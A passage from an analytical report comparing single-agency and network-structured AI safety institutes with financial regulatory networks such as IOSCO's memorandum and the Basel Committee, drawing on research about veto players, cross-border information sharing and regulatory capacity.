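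Networks are therefore likely to do well at work that one member can do on its own authority, such as running a published test on an openly available model or hosting a visiting researcher. They are likely to struggle when every member must agree, which might be the case for taking a common position on a disputed method, releasing confidential results, or warning about a domestic company's model.

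Some requests deserve a refusal. If a disclosure would be dangerous and each of five bodies has a 50% chance of noticing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) applied to NASA a theory of organisational reliability that covers both wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back. Extra vetoes make the first error less likely and the second more likely. More bodies also mean more places for a leak. If each body that holds a confidential file has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak among five bodies is nearly 10%. A developer might reasonably prefer to give its unreleased model to a single agency for this reason alone.

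### Can constraints at home make a promise more credible?

Vetoes look better for making a promise last. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, studied the effect of veto points, which he calls veto players. If one person decides, policy changes when that person changes their mind or someone else takes over. If several players must agree, one of them can change position without changing policy, because the others still prefer the current one. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and change usually becomes harder as the players' views move further apart.

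The number of bodies can therefore be misleading, because five that want the same thing will act much like one, while two that disagree strongly can block almost everything.

If an agency's head has a 90% chance each year of keeping a promise to a foreign partner, the promise has a 59% chance of surviving five years. If instead five bodies must all agree before anyone can abandon the promise, and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting to abandon it in a given year, all five will want to in only one year out of 100,000 on average. The real protection is much weaker, because an election can change the views of every body in a government at once.

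Cowhey (1993) argued in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, which discusses Japan and the United States, that domestic constraints may hold a country's leaders to international arrangements even when nothing abroad forces them to comply. Other governments will offer little more than token support to an arrangement if they doubt that the great powers will stand by it. A single minister gave the American institute its new mission in 2025, the sort of sudden change that this argument associates with weak constraints.

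Constraints can also strengthen a negotiator. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game in which negotiators must reach a deal with their foreign counterparts and get it accepted at home. The deals that people at home would accept form the negotiator's "win-set". A small win-set can help in bargaining because the negotiator can truthfully say, "I could never get it accepted at home". Putnam credits the basic idea to the economist Thomas Schelling.

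However, small win-sets are less likely to overlap, so the two sides may find no deal that both can accept. They also raise the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith but cannot deliver it. American trade negotiators once agreed to abolish a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress did not ratify the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon about textiles.

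Putnam's idea of ratification covers any decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, including informal decisions by government agencies, so it can apply to AI safety institutes. He gives the example of trade unions that withhold cooperation from an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Similarly, a laboratory in a networked institute may have no formal vote on an agreement with a foreign institute, but if it holds the data or employs the testers, the agreed work cannot go ahead without it.

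The comparison also shows a weakness in the case for networks. A laboratory that withholds its staff can stop its government from delivering on a promise, but it usually can't stop the government from abandoning the promise. Its veto then has the drawbacks Putnam describes without the benefit Tsebelis and Cowhey describe.

Even where members hold real vetoes, the effect depends on what happens if they fail to agree, which Tsebelis calls the default solution. Vetoes protect a standing arrangement between two institutes to exchange test results every month if it continues until all the members agree to end it, but they obstruct sharing if every exchange needs fresh approval. Most of the institutes' existing promises are closer to the second case, because they are non-binding and leave each act of sharing to be decided "as appropriate". For now, extra vetoes probably hinder a foreign partner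 more than they protect it. That would change if institutes adopted standing commitments that were hard to leave.

Partners also need to see the constraint. Putnam quotes Schelling on the advantage of a firm position "that is visible to its negotiating partners", as when a law limits what an American administration may offer. Foreign institutes can read a law, but they can rarely see the vetoes inside a coalition. Putnam adds that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a negotiator could not deliver or did not want to, and that some negotiators will exploit this. The spokesperson for a loose coalition can always blame another member, whereas the head of a single agency has fewer people to blame, though they can often blame a minister.

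Divisions inside a country sometimes help its partners. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted the policy and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. The governments kept nearly all their promises. A foreign institute may likewise find one member of a network that wants closer cooperation and will argue for it. If the head of a single agency is opposed, there may be nobody else to approach.

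### Predictions

These arguments depend on institutes differing only in structure, but the single agencies also tend to have more money and more AI companies nearby. An old regulator inside a network may also have a legal gateway for sharing information that a new agency lacks, however quickly the agency's head can make decisions. Governments that distrust each other will share little, whatever the structure of their institutes.

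The most useful test is to compare different kinds of work. If structure matters, the gap between single agencies and networks should be small on work that one member can do alone and wide on work that requires all the members to agree. If the gap comes from money, richer institutes should be ahead on both kinds. It also helps to study a country that changes its institute's structure, because its companies and most of its laws stay the same. Financial regulators have a longer record than the institutes, but they do a different kind of work.

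The table assumes the institutes have similar budgets, laws and political relations. "Network" means an institute whose members decide for themselves. A network with a hub that can decide for its members should behave more like a single agency where the need for members' consent is the obstacle, while keeping most of the network's advantage in expertise.

| Outcome | Single agency | Network | Evidence against the prediction |
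|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test of a publicly available model | Takes part easily | Does about as well, because one member can take part alone | Networks are largely absent even from these tests |
| Joint test of an unreleased model | Arranges it faster | Is slower, or fails, because several bodies must agree | Networks arrange such tests as often and as quickly |
| Range of expertise in joint tests | Narrower, unless it is well funded | Wider, especially in established fields such as cybersecurity | Networks cover no more subjects than single agencies with similar budgets |
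| Sharing published methods and software | Shares readily | Shares about as readily | A wide gap, which would suggest money or politics |
| Sharing confidential results or warnings | Decides faster and refuses less often | Decides more slowly and refuses more often | Networks share as much under similar laws |
| Making a new promise | Promises sooner and more specifically | Promises later or more vaguely | Networks sign equally specific agreements as quickly |
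| Delivering on a promise | Fails mainly when its head or minister is unwilling | Fails more often because a member will not cooperate | Members' refusals rarely cause failures |
| Keeping a standing promise after a change of leadership | More likely to drop it | More likely to keep it, if the members must agree to end it | Single agencies keep such promises just as often |
| Losing a body to closure or sanctions | Cooperation stops | Other members continue | Cooperation with the whole network stops |

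## What have networks of financial regulators achieved, and where have they failed?

Companies trade and borrow across borders, but the agencies that police them are national. Since the 1970s, these agencies have therefore formed *regulatory networks*, standing groups that cooperate directly, usually without a treaty. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Verdier 2009) examines three of them: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets, and the International Competition Network for antitrust authorities. Governments had earlier tried to agree on a worldwide antitrust regime through the Havana Charter of 1947, but failed.

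Networks of financial regulators, like the Network of AI safety institutes, are made up of agencies and make agreements that are not legally binding. They are much older, and researchers have measured some of their effects. Most of that research does not compare members by structure, so it provides little evidence on whether a single agency makes a better partner. It is more useful for learning which non-binding promises regulators keep.

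### The argument over regulatory networks

The American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for regulatory networks in *A New World Order* (2004). The book described a world in which courts, regulators and ministries deal directly with their foreign counterparts instead of leaving everything to diplomats. She quoted Joel Klein, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, on the value of a workshop where frontline enforcers could meet and work on practical problems together. Slaughter believed that such contacts already made national rules more alike and helped countries comply with international agreements. She thought governments could deliberately build on them to create a worldwide rule of law "without centralized global institutions".

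Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thought this far too optimistic, as he explained on the international-law blog Opinio Juris (2009). Regulators answer to legislatures, courts and industries at home, so they represent those interests when they negotiate abroad. A trade diplomat can give way on steel in return for something on farming, but a bank regulator has only bank regulation to offer. When regulators disagree over who should bear the cost of a standard, they therefore tend to weaken it, or powerful countries impose the version they prefer. Industries then press their own regulators to apply the standard loosely, and the network can neither detect this reliably nor punish it. Verdier expected such standards to break down over time.

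Some agreements would survive this pressure. Suppose two regulators both benefit if they use the same form for exchanging information and gain nothing if they use different ones. Once both use the same form, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

Countries have an incentive to loosen their rules on how much banks must hold in reserve against losses. Suppose two countries each gain 2 from a safer financial system if both keep strict rules. If only one loosens its rules, it gains 3 because its banks win business, and the strict country gains nothing. If both loosen, each gains 1. Each country therefore gains more by loosening, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had stayed strict. Countries that deal with each other every year can retaliate against one that loosens its rules, which makes loosening less attractive, but only if they can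 see it happening.

Verdier studied three regulatory networks and found that regulators in developed markets had worked together well against securities fraud. Antitrust authorities had also reduced delays and inconsistencies when several of them reviewed the same merger. Cooperation was much harder with offshore financial centres, some of which attract business because they scrutinise it lightly. Progress there involved pressure from powerful countries acting through other international bodies.

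A defender of networks answered him in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). The defender asked whether networks fail more often than treaties do, and cited the United Nations and the Law of the Sea Convention as large formal arrangements that are often inactive. He saw nothing wrong with agreements that merely coordinate, since every party to an ordinary contract also expects to benefit. He added that few scholars claimed networks could replace everything else, and that the legal scholar Kal Raustiala had written about how they complement treaties. But he conceded that the Basel Committee and IOSCO had done almost nothing during the 2008 financial crisis, and that heads of government, meeting as the G20, had led the response.

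The two men disagree more about how to judge the record than about the record itself. Both think that IOSCO does little beyond coordinating enforcement and that the Basel Committee did better at first than later. The distinction between the two kinds of problem is the more useful part of the exchange for AI safety institutes. Agreeing on how to run an automated test is mostly coordination. Telling a foreign government that a domestic company's model is dangerous is much closer to the bank example, because the company's home country bears most of the cost.

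### How the securities regulators' memorandum works

Suppose a trader buys shares through a foreign broker after a tip from an insider. The stock market's regulator can see the trade but cannot force a foreign bank to name the account's owner. By the time the regulator learns who it is, the money may be gone.

Securities regulators once had only slow ways of getting help from abroad. *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (Silvers, 2020) describes two. A court could send a formal request, called a letter rogatory, to a foreign court through diplomatic channels, which could take years. Governments could also use mutual legal assistance treaties, but those serve criminal cases, and securities investigations are usually civil. Many countries would help only if the conduct was also illegal under their own law.

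In the 1980s, pairs of regulators began signing memoranda of understanding. In many of the early ones, both sides acknowledged that they lacked the legal authority to share information and said they intended to get it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did this deliberately, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*. It planned to keep negotiating memoranda and then ask Congress to change the law so it could carry them out. A 1990 act allowed the SEC to give information to foreign authorities even when the conduct was legal in the United States, and to withhold such material from freedom-of-information requests. This was a legal gateway in the sense used for the institutes, and the SEC got it only after making promises that depended on it.

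Linking every pair of 129 regulators would also take 8,256 separate agreements. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave governments a reason to replace these agreements, because they wanted to trace terrorist money. In 2002 IOSCO created a single agreement for all regulators, the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU).

#### Getting in

Before signing the MMoU, a regulator must show that it can obtain bank records, trading records and the names of the people who really own an account, and that its law lets it pass them to a foreign regulator. It must also be able to take testimony. Many applicants could join only after persuading their legislatures to create exceptions to laws such as bank secrecy rules or "blocking statutes", which make it a crime to give certain information to foreign authorities.

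Silvers illustrates a typical application with an imaginary regulator, based on real cases. Political pressure to join begins in January 2010, and in March the regulator and its government propose the necessary changes to the law. In April the regulator applies and fills in a detailed questionnaire. A verification team studies the answers and drafts a recommendation by July. The team usually consists of nine regulators from different parts of the world, including some who know the applicant. In November a screening group of IOSCO members invites the applicant to discuss its case. The group meets only twice a year, so a request for further changes delays the application by about six months. The applicant passes, its new law takes effect in January 2011, and it signs in February.

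IOSCO also published the names of regulators that fell short. It listed full signatories in the memorandum's Appendix A and members that still needed legal changes in Appendix B. South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to Appendix A in 2010, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight*. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* counted 67 full signatories and another 43 jurisdictions that had gone through verification and were expected to remove the remaining obstacles. Regulators could use the lists to check whether a partner was able to cooperate before they needed its help in an investigation.

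#### What signatories owe each other

Signatories cannot refuse a request on the common grounds that the conduct is legal at home, that bank secrecy prevents disclosure, or that they have no interest of their own in the case. They are also supposed to make reasonable efforts to volunteer information that might be useful to a partner. For some other kinds of help, signatories need only provide the "fullest assistance permissible".

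No court can enforce the MMoU, and no parliament ratified it. The pressure to sign comes from what a regulator loses by staying out. In 2005 IOSCO gave its members five years to sign or lose their voting rights. The International Monetary Fund takes MMoU membership into account when it assesses a country's financial system. In 2013 IOSCO resolved to gradually reduce non-signatories' influence over its key decisions because it saw them as a potential safe haven for wrongdoers (CMS, *IOSCO*, 2013). A group of members also monitors how well signatories perform.

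The institutes' Network has no equivalent process for checking beforehand whether a new member's law would let it share information. The Network also lacks the leverage to copy the IOSCO model, because a country that stayed out today would lose little. Regulators wanted a vote in IOSCO because it sets standards for the world's securities markets, and governments cared about the IMF's opinion of them.

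### Signatories and requests

The MMoU had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Growth was slow at first, and it took about eight years to reach 67 signatories. Markets Media put the total at 97 of 125 eligible members around 2013, when Andorra and Vietnam signed. SEC chair Paul Atkins has since spoken of more than 130 signatories, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Calls for Deeper Cross-Border Regulatory Cooperation*.

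Requests for information grew much faster, from 56 in 2003 to 3,330 in 2016, 4,803 in 2017 and 5,532 in 2021. France, the United States and the United Kingdom together made about a third of the requests in 2016, with roughly 330 to 370 each, so no single country dominated. Even in 2021 there was less than one request for every possible pair of signatories, so most pairs probably have little contact. For them, the MMoU's main advantage is that a channel for requests already exists when a case comes up.

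These counts show how many requests regulators sent, but not how many were answered in full or how quickly. Markets also became more international over the same period, which would have produced more cross-border cases anyway. Still, regulators would probably not have kept sending thousands of requests a year if they usually got nothing back.

#### The stricter version

In March 2017 IOSCO approved an Enhanced MMoU. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, explains in *IOSCO EMMOU* that the new version also covers auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, the power to compel people to attend interviews, and guidance on freezing assets. IOSCO wants every signatory of the original to move to the new version eventually.

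Few regulators have signed the enhanced agreement. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, which covers futures and other derivatives, signed in May 2019. In May 2025 Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 earlier signatories, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025). That makes 30 in eight years, less than half of what the original agreement had after a similar time. Part of the reason may be that a country needs stronger domestic powers to qualify. Regulators are also under less pressure to sign, because IOSCO expects members to sign one version or the other, so those that have already signed the original lose nothing by waiting.

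A similar pattern would not be surprising among AI safety institutes. Many countries might sign an agreement to share published methods and ordinary test results, but far fewer might sign one that covered developers' confidential files. An agreement with two levels at least lets willing countries share more without waiting for the rest, and shows which countries are willing.

### Did the memorandum change anything?

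Lawyers had good reason to doubt that an unenforceable text would matter. Roger Silvers, an accounting professor at the University of Utah, has done much of the research testing whether it did. Because regulators joined at different times, he could compare countries that had joined with countries that had not yet joined.

#### Enforcement against foreign companies

The 2020 study covers foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States. The SEC must police these companies, but much of the evidence it needs is in their home countries. The sample includes 1,652 companies from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010, for a total of 14,592 firm-years (one company in one year).

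Silvers found that the SEC took action in 0.63% of firm-years when the company's home regulator had not joined the MMoU and in 1.92% when it had, about three times as often. This raw comparison does not isolate the MMoU's effect, because the SEC was becoming more active in general. It took two actions against foreign companies in 2000 and 24 in 2005, and Congress tightened the law on corporate fraud in between. Silvers therefore ran a regression that controlled for factors such as a company's size, its share-price movements and whether private investors had sued it.

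In the regression, joining was associated with almost three times the odds of SEC action (an odds ratio of 2.79). The ratio fell to 2.18 when Silvers also allowed for permanent differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same year. Applied to the starting rate of 0.63%, the lower ratio gives about 1.4%. The increase is less than one extra action per hundred companies each year, but it more than doubles the earlier rate.

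The result held when he left out the United Kingdom and Canada, which supplied many of the companies, and when he left out the countries that joined first. But the study covers only the actions of the SEC, which made just an eighth of the requests under the MMoU in 2017. And since many countries had to change their laws to join, the study can't separate the effect of the memorandum from the effect of the new laws. This second limitation may not matter much to a government designing something similar, because the screening gave countries a reason to change their laws.

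The same study tested whether traders noticed. Share dealers buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and the gap, called the bid-ask spread, tends to widen when they fear that the other party knows something they don't. Silvers compared shares listed outside their home country with purely domestic shares in the same country and quarter, before and after both regulators involved had joined. The cross-border shares' spreads fell by 18% to 35%, depending on the statistical model. Domestic shares are a good comparison because a general improvement in a country's market would have affected them too.

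#### Investment between countries

In *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, Silvers (2021) examines whether people invest more in a foreign country's shares once the two countries' regulators can help each other. The data come from an IMF survey of shareholdings between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017.

A link exists only when both regulators have joined, so the same country acquires links at different times. Singapore joined in 2005 and was linked to Germany at once, to Denmark in 2006, to the Netherlands in 2007 and to Switzerland in 2010. This variation allowed Silvers to control for anything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language, and for anything that happened to either the investing or the receiving country in a given year. A boom in Singapore, for example, should attract money from linked and unlinked countries alike.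 The estimate depends on whether investment between a pair rose by more than these factors would predict when the link formed.

The main model gives a coefficient of 0.105 on a logarithmic scale, or an increase of about 11% (e^0.105 − 1), with a wide 95% range of about 4% to 19%. An older method that Silvers considers less reliable gives 20%.

Silvers translates the 11% into roughly $1.8 trillion by applying it to average cross-border shareholdings of $16.8 trillion. That probably overstates what the MMoU caused, because the $16.8 trillion includes pairs of countries that had no link for some or all of the period. He also points out that some of the effect could be investors withdrawing less money than they otherwise would have.

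About 78% of the increase came in the year the link formed. Regulators could not have brought many new cases that quickly, so investors may have responded to the commitment itself, or to the legal changes that came before it. Alternatively, something else may have improved relations between those countries, although it would have had to happen for many different pairs just as their links formed. Silvers does not rule this out, but argues that it is unlikely because the timing often depended on obscure legal details and the verification team's workload.

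Other work on the same memorandum is mixed. A study by Mark Lang, Silvers and colleagues found that investment funds moved money into foreign companies listed in the United States once the companies' home regulators had joined. According to Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit*, the effect was particularly strong for countries that had lacked a working relationship with the SEC. But the study did not find that total investment between countries rose. Silvers attributes this to a design that could not control for changes in how attractive each country was. Hayes and Silvers (2024), in *Institutional mobility in global capital markets*, found that cooperation between regulators is also associated with the volume of cross-border deals.

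One researcher therefore contributed to all of these studies, and he listed the SEC as an affiliation in the 2020 one. The studies are carefully designed, but the evidence would be stronger if people with no connection to the original work had reproduced the results.

#### The spread of insider-trading rules

In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) tracked 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 to see which banned insider trading and which enforced the ban. Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt the rules. IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules after adopting them.

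The second finding is more surprising, because a forum for exchanging good practice has no power over its members. Regular contact may teach officials how to investigate such cases, or make them embarrassed to have a law they never use. Regulators who already meant to enforce their laws may also have been more eager to join. The study measures IOSCO membership in general, mostly before the MMoU had many signatories, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

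Something similar might happen with AI safety institutes. Close ties with the British or American institute could lead a smaller country to adopt that institute's tests, and membership of the Network might help it keep using them properly. Nobody has tested this, and the Network is probably too young for any effect to show.

#### Those who stay outside

Austin (2016) argued that securities regulators had failed to keep pace with the growth of cross-border trading, and that IOSCO should do more to coordinate them. Her argument is compatible with Silvers' results, because a very low rate of enforcement is still low after it triples.

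Cooperation can also make it more profitable for a country to stay out. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, Silvers (2021, *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*) warned that as more countries cooperate, the remaining ones become more attractive to companies that want to avoid oversight. He thought supervisors might need almost every country to take part. The same concern applies to AI if developers can choose where to test and release their models, although leading developers can't move as easily as shell companies because they depend on large data centres and scarce staff.

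### Bank capital and the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee deals with a harder problem. A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers complain that holding more reduces their profits and puts them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals with laxer rules. Each country therefore benefits when the others are strict but has a reason to be lenient with its own banks.

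The Basel Committee's first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Regulators wrote it into their national rules without a treaty, and according to Verdier, it raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. After that, banks gradually persuaded their regulators to apply it more loosely, and the Committee could do very little about it. The next accord, Basel II, brought the rules closer to the banks' own methods of measuring risk.

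For example, a bank must hold $8 million of capital against a $100 million loan that counts in full. If the bank's own model rates the same loan as half as risky, the requirement falls to $4 million. Such models can be more accurate than a crude rule, but a bank profits when its model gives a low estimate of risk.

*Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis* notes that Northern Rock in Britain, and Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in the United States, all counted as fully compliant with Basel II before they collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In these cases, the agreement was inadequate even though its members had followed it. AI safety institutes could make the same mistake by agreeing on tests that every developer could pass but that missed dangerous abilities.

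The network approach also left large gaps. Verdier (2013) contrasts the detailed rules on bank capital with years of negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. Regulators seem to have written the most rules where they already had a forum and a habit of working together, not necessarily where the risk was greatest.

#### Peer assessments

From 2012, after the crisis, the Committee had teams of regulators from other countries check a member's regulations against the Basel standard. It published their reports with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. This was meant to fix the weakness Verdier had described, since members could now see who was departing from the agreement.

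The assessments worked best on members that could easily change. Brazil, China and Switzerland each amended some of their rules during their assessments, and each received the top grade in 2013. In December 2014 the United States received the second-highest grade, and the European Union received the third, "materially non-compliant". One of the main reasons for the EU's grade was an exemption that let banks hold no capital against certain losses on derivatives contracts with ordinary companies.

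The EU kept the exemption when it revised its bank capital law in 2024, ten years after the poor grade. The Committee could publish its criticism but could not impose a penalty, and European companies and their banks wanted the exemption to stay. IOSCO, by contrast, could threaten to take away a member's vote.

The newest part of the rules has been delayed. In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. The limits were due to apply from January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. The EU began to apply most of the package in January 2025 but put off the part on trading risk. Britain moved its start date to January 2027. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and, after strong opposition from the banks, announced a much milder plan in September 2024. At the end of 2025 they still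 had no final rule.

Murphy and Skinner (2025) observe in *Sovereignty and Legitimacy in International Banking Law* that national versions of the Basel rules usually differ only slightly from the standard, yet the American proposal drew intense scrutiny of the whole process's legitimacy. Critics could object that regulators had negotiated the rules abroad before the public had any say. The Basel Committee's informality had made agreement easier to reach, but it gave the agreement little political protection in the United States.

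### Are AI safety institutes more like fraud investigators or bank regulators?

One advantage the securities regulators had over the institutes is that they can order a bank or broker at home to hand over records, so they have information to share once the law allows it. Most institutes depend on developers' consent, so a legal gateway for sharing information would be of little use if a developer stopped providing it. A gateway might even make a developer more cautious, because anything it gave one institute could reach several governments.

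The reciprocity on which securities regulators rely is also weaker in AI safety. Two regulators looking for a fraudster usually want the same thing, and the one that helps now may need help later. The suspect is seldom important to the economy of the country that holds the records, whereas a frontier AI company may well be. Only a few countries have such a company, so Britain and the United States would receive most of the requests for confidential information about models, while a country such as Kenya would have little to offer in return.

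Much of the institutes' current work avoids this difficulty. Writing guides to automated testing, sharing software and running joint exercises on publicly available models resemble the coordination that networks do well. Issuing warnings about unreleased models or setting a common threshold for what counts as too dangerous would be more like agreeing on bank capital rules. Judging by the Basel record, members would probably agree early and then apply the rules loosely or late, unless partners can check what each member does and penalize those that fall short.

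Applicant screening is the easiest part of the IOSCO model for institutes to borrow, and it would matter most for institutes that are networks. A single agency could answer a questionnaire about its powers by itself, but INESIA would have to explain which of its four members holds each kind of information, whether that member may send it abroad and who could block the transfer. China's CnAISDA would have to do the same for eight members. Foreign partners now have to guess at these answers, so publishing them would help even if they showed that the institute could not share the information.

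## Did countries with one financial regulator cooperate better than countries with several?

Financial regulation is the closest parallel to national AI safety institutes, because countries divide the same work in different ways. Some give a whole field to one agency. The United States had four federal bank regulators in the 2000s, and its states regulate insurance separately. If structure affects international cooperation, countries with several regulators should find it harder to agree on a position, exchange information and keep their promises.

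The evidence partly supports the idea that countries with one financial regulator cooperated better. Countries do better internationally when someone can speak and decide for them, but having a single agency doesn't guarantee this, and a group of agencies can sometimes manage it. Much of the research also measures influence, meaning how often other countries accept a country's preferred rules. Influence differs from cooperation because a country can get its way by blocking everyone else.

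### Regulatory capacity

*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) argues that a large market gives a country only potential power over international rules. To use that power, the country's regulators must be able to write rules, notice when companies break them and punish the offenders. Earlier political scientists had explained influence mainly by market size, since foreign companies want to sell in a large market and their governments therefore adapt to its rules. Bach and Newman call the regulators' ability regulatory capacity and divide it into expertise, coherence and the legal power to impose penalties. Coherence means that the law clearly assigns responsibility for a field, so that agencies don't compete to set the agenda.

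This measure of capacity multiplies the scores for expertise, coherence and penalties, so a zero on any one gives a total of zero. For example, a regulator that scores 0.6 out of 1 on each part has a capacity of 0.22. One that scores 0.9 on expertise and coherence but 0.2 on penalties has a capacity of 0.16, although its average score is higher.

Coherence is the part that most closely matches the difference between a single-agency and a network-form institute. It requires only that one actor can claim the authority to represent the country. Foreign governments have little reason to change their rules for a regulator whose domestic rivals are pursuing a different strategy. A coherent country can still contain many conflicting interests, so the concept is compatible with Putnam's argument that opposition at home can strengthen a negotiator.

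Bach and Newman tested the idea on two fields, securities and personal data. In securities, the United States had a strong regulator, the SEC. In the 1980s, the SEC publicly considered shutting out foreign traders who would not waive their home countries' secrecy protections, then offered foreign authorities memoranda of understanding. By 2001, it was party to about 50 of the more than 250 bilateral memoranda in force. American rules also spread. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did.

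Market size does not explain when Europe gained influence. In 1983, American stock markets were almost five times as large as the five main European markets combined, and by 1991 they were less than twice as large. Yet American regulators were still rejecting European demands in the early 1990s. Europe gained influence only around 2000, when American markets had settled at about two and a half times the size of the European ones.

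Stock exchanges or junior finance ministry officials once represented several European countries in IOSCO. By 1994, every EU member had created an independent securities regulator, and these regulators then formed a joint committee. In 2002, the EU required a single regulator to oversee all the operations of each financial conglomerate, and American regulators had to revise their rules so that American firms could meet the European standard.

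In data protection, the strengths were reversed, and Europe set the rules even though American online sales to consumers were more than five times Europe's in 2000. A 1995 EU directive let European regulators block transfers of personal data to countries with weak privacy laws. In the United States, four federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy and barely coordinated. Nearly thirty countries copied the European model, and American companies had to follow European rules when they handled Europeans' data.

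The United States did much better in a later dispute over airline passenger records. Its customs officials had clear authority to block flights from countries that refused to hand over the records, and the EU agreed to supply some of the data. This is the best part of the comparison because the country's strength differed between the two areas while its wealth and general politics stayed much the same.

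These cases still cannot separate the effect of coherence from that of other factors. In privacy, the United States also lacked a dedicated agency, a comprehensive law and the power to punish companies, any of which could explain its weakness. In the published version of their argument, Bach and Newman (2007) describe the two fields as a first test.

Europe also gained its influence without one central agency. National data protection authorities kept their own staff and powers and spoke through a joint body, the Article 29 Group, which had a permanent secretariat run by the European Commission. The securities regulators' committee worked similarly. Both were networks with a hub, which Provan and Kenis would recommend for a group of that size.

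Most AI safety institutes, apart from the EU AI Office, cannot impose penalties, so they would score close to zero on regulatory capacity however coherent they were. An institute can still influence its partners through good tests or access to unreleased models, but Bach and Newman's theory doesn't cover this.

### Speaking with one voice

Private organisations write many of the rules of international business. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets rules for company accounts in more than a hundred countries, and two other bodies, the ISO and the IEC, produce about 85% of international standards for manufactured goods. In *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence in these organisations depends on how well its own standard-setters pass on information in time and present a single position.

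*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), published in The Regulatory Review, summarizes a comparison of finance and product standards. American interests tended to win in finance, where American institutions could present a single position and European ones could not. European interests tended to win on product standards, where only European institutions could do so. This counts against explanations based on general American or European power, which would predict the same winner in both fields.

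The evidence comes from surveys of more than 2,000 companies and over 200 interviews. Büthe and Mattli (2008) reported the raw results of the accounting survey in *Assessing the IASB*. They drew a random sample of 600 to 800 listed companies in each of four countries, giving larger companies a greater chance of selection. They asked the chief financial officer or another senior manager to respond, and on average more than 20% did. The 749 responses, one per company, came from the United States (208), Britain (212), Germany (194) and France (135).

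The table compares some of the answers. The first three rows include only companies that had tried the method. The fourth covers the reasons companies gave for not trying to influence a standard.

| Answer | US companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing comment letters is effective | 93% | 51% |
| Testifying at public hearings is effective | 89% | 40% |
| Contacting the national accounting board is effective | 64% | 60% |
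| The national board adequately represents us at the IASB | 49% | 47% |
| We usually hear of a new standard by the time the draft is open for comment | 56% | 67% |
| We are satisfied with how early we get information | 34% | 52% |

The first two rows fit the theory well, but the others do not. If American companies did better because their national board represented them better, they should have rated it well above its European counterparts, but they rated it about the same. The European companies also heard about new standards earlier, although timely information is one of the theory's two sources of influence. This may be partly because only 18% of the American companies used the international standards at the time, so the others had less reason to keep track of them.

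The American figure of 93% also comes from fewer than 90 companies, because only 120 answered the question about how often they tried to influence standards, and 28% of those never had. It also reflects what managers believed, and they could be wrong about why a rule changed. The book's chapter *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, which gives a fuller analysis, still concludes that American companies were considerably more successful than European ones. It attributes this to the close fit between the IASB and the American accounting board, and to Europe's fragmented accounting governance.

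Another possible explanation is that the IASB wanted the United States to adopt its standards. In November 2008, the SEC published a plan that could have made them compulsory for American companies from 2014. The IASB had good reason to listen to American companies, whoever represented them, because the United States was the world's largest capital market. This may account for some of the American advantage in accounting, but it can't explain why Europe won on product standards, so it doesn't refute the one-voice argument.

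The European side of the accounting comparison also consisted of several countries, each with its own national board. The survey is therefore better evidence about a bloc without a common voice than about a country that divides one job among several agencies. In the AI Network, it is most relevant to the EU and France.

### Basel II and the four American bank regulators

The dispute over Basel II, the accord that gave banks' own risk models a larger role, is a clearer case of division within one country. The United States needed a version that all four of its federal bank regulators would accept. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, the Federal Reserve supervised bank holding companies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits and supervised many smaller banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings institutions.

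U.S. regulators disagreed in public before the Basel Committee had finished Basel II. After a hearing in 2003, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a bill that would have required the regulators to agree on a position for the Basel negotiations, but it never became law. In Institutional Investor's *Basel Under Threat*, John Hawke, the head of the OCC, called the proposed rules too complex and said he would not approve them until he had considered the banks' objections. That December, *US regulators split over the future of Basel II* described the Federal Reserve as the accord's main supporter, while the OCC and the FDIC had doubts.

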